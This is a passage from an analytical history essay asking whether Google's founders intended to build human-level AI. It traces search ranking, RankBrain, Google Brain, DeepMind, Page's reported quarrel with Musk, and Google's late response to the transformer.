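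Google built such a model but didn't use it. *Machines versus humans at Google* (2008) quotes the computer scientist Anand Rajaraman, who heard from Peter Norvig that the best learned model was as good as the hand-tuned formula and sometimes better. Norvig suggested two reasons for keeping the formula. The experts who had written it believed, out of hubris, that they could do better than a machine, and the search team feared that a learned model would make catastrophic errors on queries very different from the examples it was trained on.

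The fear was sensible, because engineers can inspect a formula they wrote. *The perils of tweaking Google by hand* (2007) describes a search for "French Revolution" that returned too many pages about the recent French presidential election, in which candidates had talked about revolutions in policy. The engineers fixed this by changing the formula. In 2010 Google tested more than 6,000 changes to its search engine and kept about 500.

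This is what getting "incrementally closer" looked like in practice. It fits Page's answer in 2000 quite well, but is much harder to reconcile with the idea that Google's real purpose was AI. A reader who commented on the 2008 post pointed out that Google's executives had always said the way to intelligence was huge amounts of data and learning, yet they weren't applying this to ranking.

Google did use machine learning elsewhere. MacKenzie (2025), in *The Future of Search*, dates Google Translate to 2006 and notes that the company's researchers have worked on language for more than twenty years. Google's hiring is also ambiguous evidence of whether it set out to build human-level AI. Norvig, who joined in 2001, co-wrote the standard AI textbook, but Google put him in charge of search quality.

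The source of Google's money doesn't settle much either. MacKenzie writes that most of it has come from ads beside search results since the company's earliest years. In 2024 those ads brought in nearly $200 billion of the $350 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned. Ads could have been a way to pay for AI. They also gave Google a reason to be careful with it, since a machine that gives you the right thing leaves less room for a page of links with ads next to them.

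Brin's account of the early company does little to support the claim that Google set out to build human-level AI. At Stanford in December 2025, he was asked what he and Page had done right at the start (transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)*, 2025). He named Page's ambition, the mission to organize the world's information, and a research culture that came from their time as doctoral students. He also recalled early hires with deep technical skills, such as Urs Hölzle. He called it "a twist of fate" that hard technical problems had become so important, and said Google had "lucked out" by taking that direction early.

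By then Brin had good reason to say that AI had been the plan all along, but he described the result as luck. He may have been modest, since he kept deflecting his hosts' praise, but people who carry out a 25-year plan don't usually describe it that way.

### 2011 to 2016: RankBrain, Google Brain and DeepMind

In 2015, Google gave machine learning a major role in ranking search results with a system called RankBrain. *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines* (Clark, 2015) explains that RankBrain turns words and phrases into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Phrases with similar meanings get similar lists, so RankBrain can guess which known phrases are close in meaning to an unfamiliar one and filter the results accordingly. One of Google's examples was a question about the title of "the consumer at the highest level of a food chain". An engine that matches words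 might return results about shoppers, but the person asking wants the term for a top predator.

About 15 percent of each day's queries were new to Google, and RankBrain handled those especially well, although the search team of 2008 had expected a learned model to fail on such queries. Google also asked its search engineers to guess which of several pages its search engine would rank on top. The engineers were right 70 percent of the time, and RankBrain was right 80 percent of the time. Within a few months, RankBrain was the third most important of the hundreds of signals Google used to rank results.

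Greg Corrado, a research scientist at Google, told Clark that the other signals came from people's discoveries about search and that "there's no learning" in them. If he was right, learning was still new in 2015 to the part of Google that Page talked about in 2000. The project started with about five engineers. Clark calls it part of a "half-decade-long push" into AI, which would have begun around 2010.

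Even then the change was partial. In 2017 Google's Gary Illyes said that he didn't see machine learning taking over most of the ranking, because it was too hard to debug, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2017). The change of leadership was clearer. MarTech's *What's Next, As Google's Head Of Search Leaves* reports that in early 2016 Amit Singhal, who had joined Google in 2000 and ran search, handed over to John Giannandrea, the company's head of machine learning. The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* quotes Google's explanation that machine intelligence was crucial to its "Search vision" of building an intelligent assistant. That spring Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote that the world was moving from "mobile first" to "AI first". He was describing how people would use computers, and didn't say that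 Google was trying to build AGI.

Research had started before the product changes. Google Brain, the company's neural network group, began in 2011 around the engineer Jeff Dean. Brin said at Stanford that it grew out of Dean's enthusiasm rather than any instruction from the founders. Dean was in Brin's division, and Brin says he told him, "you do whatever you want." When Dean reported that the system could tell cats from dogs, Brin thought that was cool. Soon Dean's group was producing neural networks that did some of the work of search. Brin's willingness to trust Dean and pay for the work is some evidence that Google set out to build human-level AI, but his account suggests that the project wasn't the company's main purpose.

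At the end of 2012 Google hired Ray Kurzweil, an inventor famous for predicting that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. This suggests that Google did not dismiss the idea of AGI. But his job was to help computers understand language, which Page's search engine also needed.

Google's purchase of DeepMind for more than $500 million in January 2014 is harder to explain by search alone. *The Control Key* (Isaacson, 2023) describes DeepMind as a company that wanted to design computers that could learn to think like humans. It had no search product, and its best-known program learned to play Atari video games. Page told Charlie Rose that DeepMind continued the work on search, and Google was also buying researchers in a field it was starting to use everywhere. Even so, the purchase is the first large expense that makes much more sense if Page wanted general intelligence.

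The idea may not have come from inside Google. Isaacson reports that Elon Musk, then a close friend of Page's, told Page about DeepMind. According to Fortune (2023), Musk later tried to persuade DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis not to sell to Google, because Musk didn't want Page to control the future of AI.

### Page's quarrel with Musk

Page and Musk disagreed about what would happen if machines surpassed people, and their disagreement reached its height at a party in Napa Valley. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, writes in *Life 3.0* (2017) that the debate went on past midnight while a growing circle of guests listened. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times article, describes the same party and draws on interviews with more than 80 people, including two of the guests. Isaacson wrote his version as Musk's biographer. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful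 Apocalyptics'* summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* essay that relies on Tegmark's book. Musk told the story under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015.

| Account | Date given | What Page is supposed to have argued |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | July 18, 2015 | Digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let it be free |
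| Metz and colleagues | July 2015 | People will merge with machines, many kinds of intelligence will compete, and the best will win |
| Isaacson, *The Control Key* | 2013 | Machines surpassing people would be the next stage of evolution, and a conscious machine would be just as valuable |
| Slashdot | 2017 | It would be wrong to restrain digital minds |
| Musk's testimony | 2015 | It would be fine if AI wiped out all humans, so long as the AI survived |

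The party almost certainly took place in July 2015. Tegmark gives the exact day, and Metz and colleagues say it was for Musk's 44th birthday, which fell that summer. The 2017 date is the year Tegmark's book came out. Isaacson may have the wrong year, or he may be describing an earlier argument, since he says that Musk kept raising the subject in late-night conversations with Page. The year matters because an argument in 2013, unlike one in 2015, would show that Page held these views before he bought DeepMind and that they could have been a reason for buying it.

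All the accounts except Slashdot's short summary report that Page accused Musk of favoring his own species, with the insult spelled "specieist", "specist" or "speciesist". They differ on how extreme Page's other remarks were. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this "would be fine". Tegmark reports nothing as extreme. He describes Page as expecting things to go well and worrying that paranoia about AI will delay a digital utopia.

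Tegmark is a better witness than Musk. He worries about AI, yet he writes warmly about Page, and he published his account within about two years. Musk testified more than a decade later, with a great deal at stake. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk wanted over $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, and that he told the court OpenAI existed because of Page's insult. Portraying Page as frightening helps Musk explain why he gave at least $38 million to a nonprofit.

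Musk told the story under oath, which gives it some weight, but his testimony doesn't provide another witness. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told". According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), the judge had told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, so the jury didn't need to decide whether the story was true. Musk also testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. This is an exaggeration by a rival, but it shows how Google's position looked from outside after it bought DeepMind.

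Even in Tegmark's milder version, Page was talking about something much larger than answering queries. His remarks are the best evidence that he came to value general intelligence for its own sake. But they don't show what he wanted in 2000, and a person can have strong opinions about cosmic evolution without running a company according to them.

### 2017 to 2026: the transformer and the late response

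In 2017 eight current and former Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design that made today's large language models possible. MacKenzie explains it with the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired." In French, the pronoun depends on whether "it" means the animal or the street, because the two nouns have different genders. Google Translate used the pronoun for the street, presumably because that word is nearer. Page had used the same kind of problem, with the Eiffel Tower, in his letter for 2013. A transformer relates every word in the sentence directly to every other word, however far apart they are. Its calculations can also run in parallel, which made it practical to train much larger models on much more text.

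If Google had been waiting since 2000 for a way to build a machine that understands the Web, the paper provided one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had worked at Google, said he saw its importance the next day. Its importance was less obvious at Google. In a longer draft of the essay, MacKenzie quotes an employee who read the paper with coworkers and found it about as promising as several others.

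Google's researchers used the transformer to build a chatbot, first called Meena and later LaMDA, but the company wouldn't release it. Executives remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. Niki Parmar, one of the transformer's inventors, said Google preferred to improve its existing products. Google made an all-out effort only after ChatGPT succeeded, and 80,000 employees helped test its chatbot Bard.

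At Stanford, Brin said that Google "messed up", that it hadn't taken the transformer seriously enough, and that it was too scared to give people a chatbot because "chatbots say dumb things". He also said that Google had underinvested in computing power for the new models. Fear of embarrassment could explain why a company that badly wanted AGI would keep a chatbot in the laboratory, but not why it would be slow to build bigger models there, particularly when Page had said in 2007 that AI would mostly be a matter of computation. Page was chief executive of Alphabet until the end of 2019, so his successors aren't solely to blame.

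In Google's defense, Brin pointed out that it already had the data centers, the researchers, and its own AI chips, which it had been developing for about 12 years. Those resources are why it could catch up. But by his account, for several years Google mostly did not use them to try to build human-level AI.

Google is now open about this aim. It merged Google Brain with DeepMind in 2023, and in May 2025 Brin said at Google's developer conference that the company intended Gemini to be the first AGI. He had retired shortly before the pandemic. In an interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed in May 2025, he mentioned a man from OpenAI when explaining why he went back to work. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that Brin was programming for Gemini and that Page was involved "in more strategic ways". In June 2026, Brin discussed how specialized models were becoming general and how to define superintelligence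 (*Sergey Brin*, 2026). He had said at Stanford that nobody knows how smart a machine can get.

### Continuity or hindsight?

Someone who believes Google set out to build human-level AI can make a good case from this history. Page talked about AI when doing so brought Google no obvious commercial advantage. Neural networks didn't work well enough to justify a large investment until about 2012, so a patient person who wanted AI in 2003 would have collected data, built huge numbers of computers, hired excellent researchers and waited, as Google did. Once the methods improved, Google funded Dean and bought DeepMind while Page was in charge, well before most large companies took AGI seriously. On this view, the hand-tuned ranking was just how Google made money in the meantime.

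A search company with no interest in AGI would also have collected data, bought computers and hired excellent researchers, so these facts don't show whether Google was pursuing AGI. Choices where search and AGI called for different things are better evidence, and in those Google's behavior before 2014 looks like that of a search company. It kept a hand-tuned formula when a learned one was as good. It left neural networks to an employee who happened to love them. Even after it bought DeepMind, it was slow to scale up the transformer.

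Page's 2005 letter shows that he was interested in building human-level AI early on, and by 2014 he was spending serious money on general intelligence, so it would go too far to say that people invented the aim afterward. But the idea that AGI guided Google's decisions in its first decade, when the company's engineers were still adjusting the ranking by hand, is a later interpretation.
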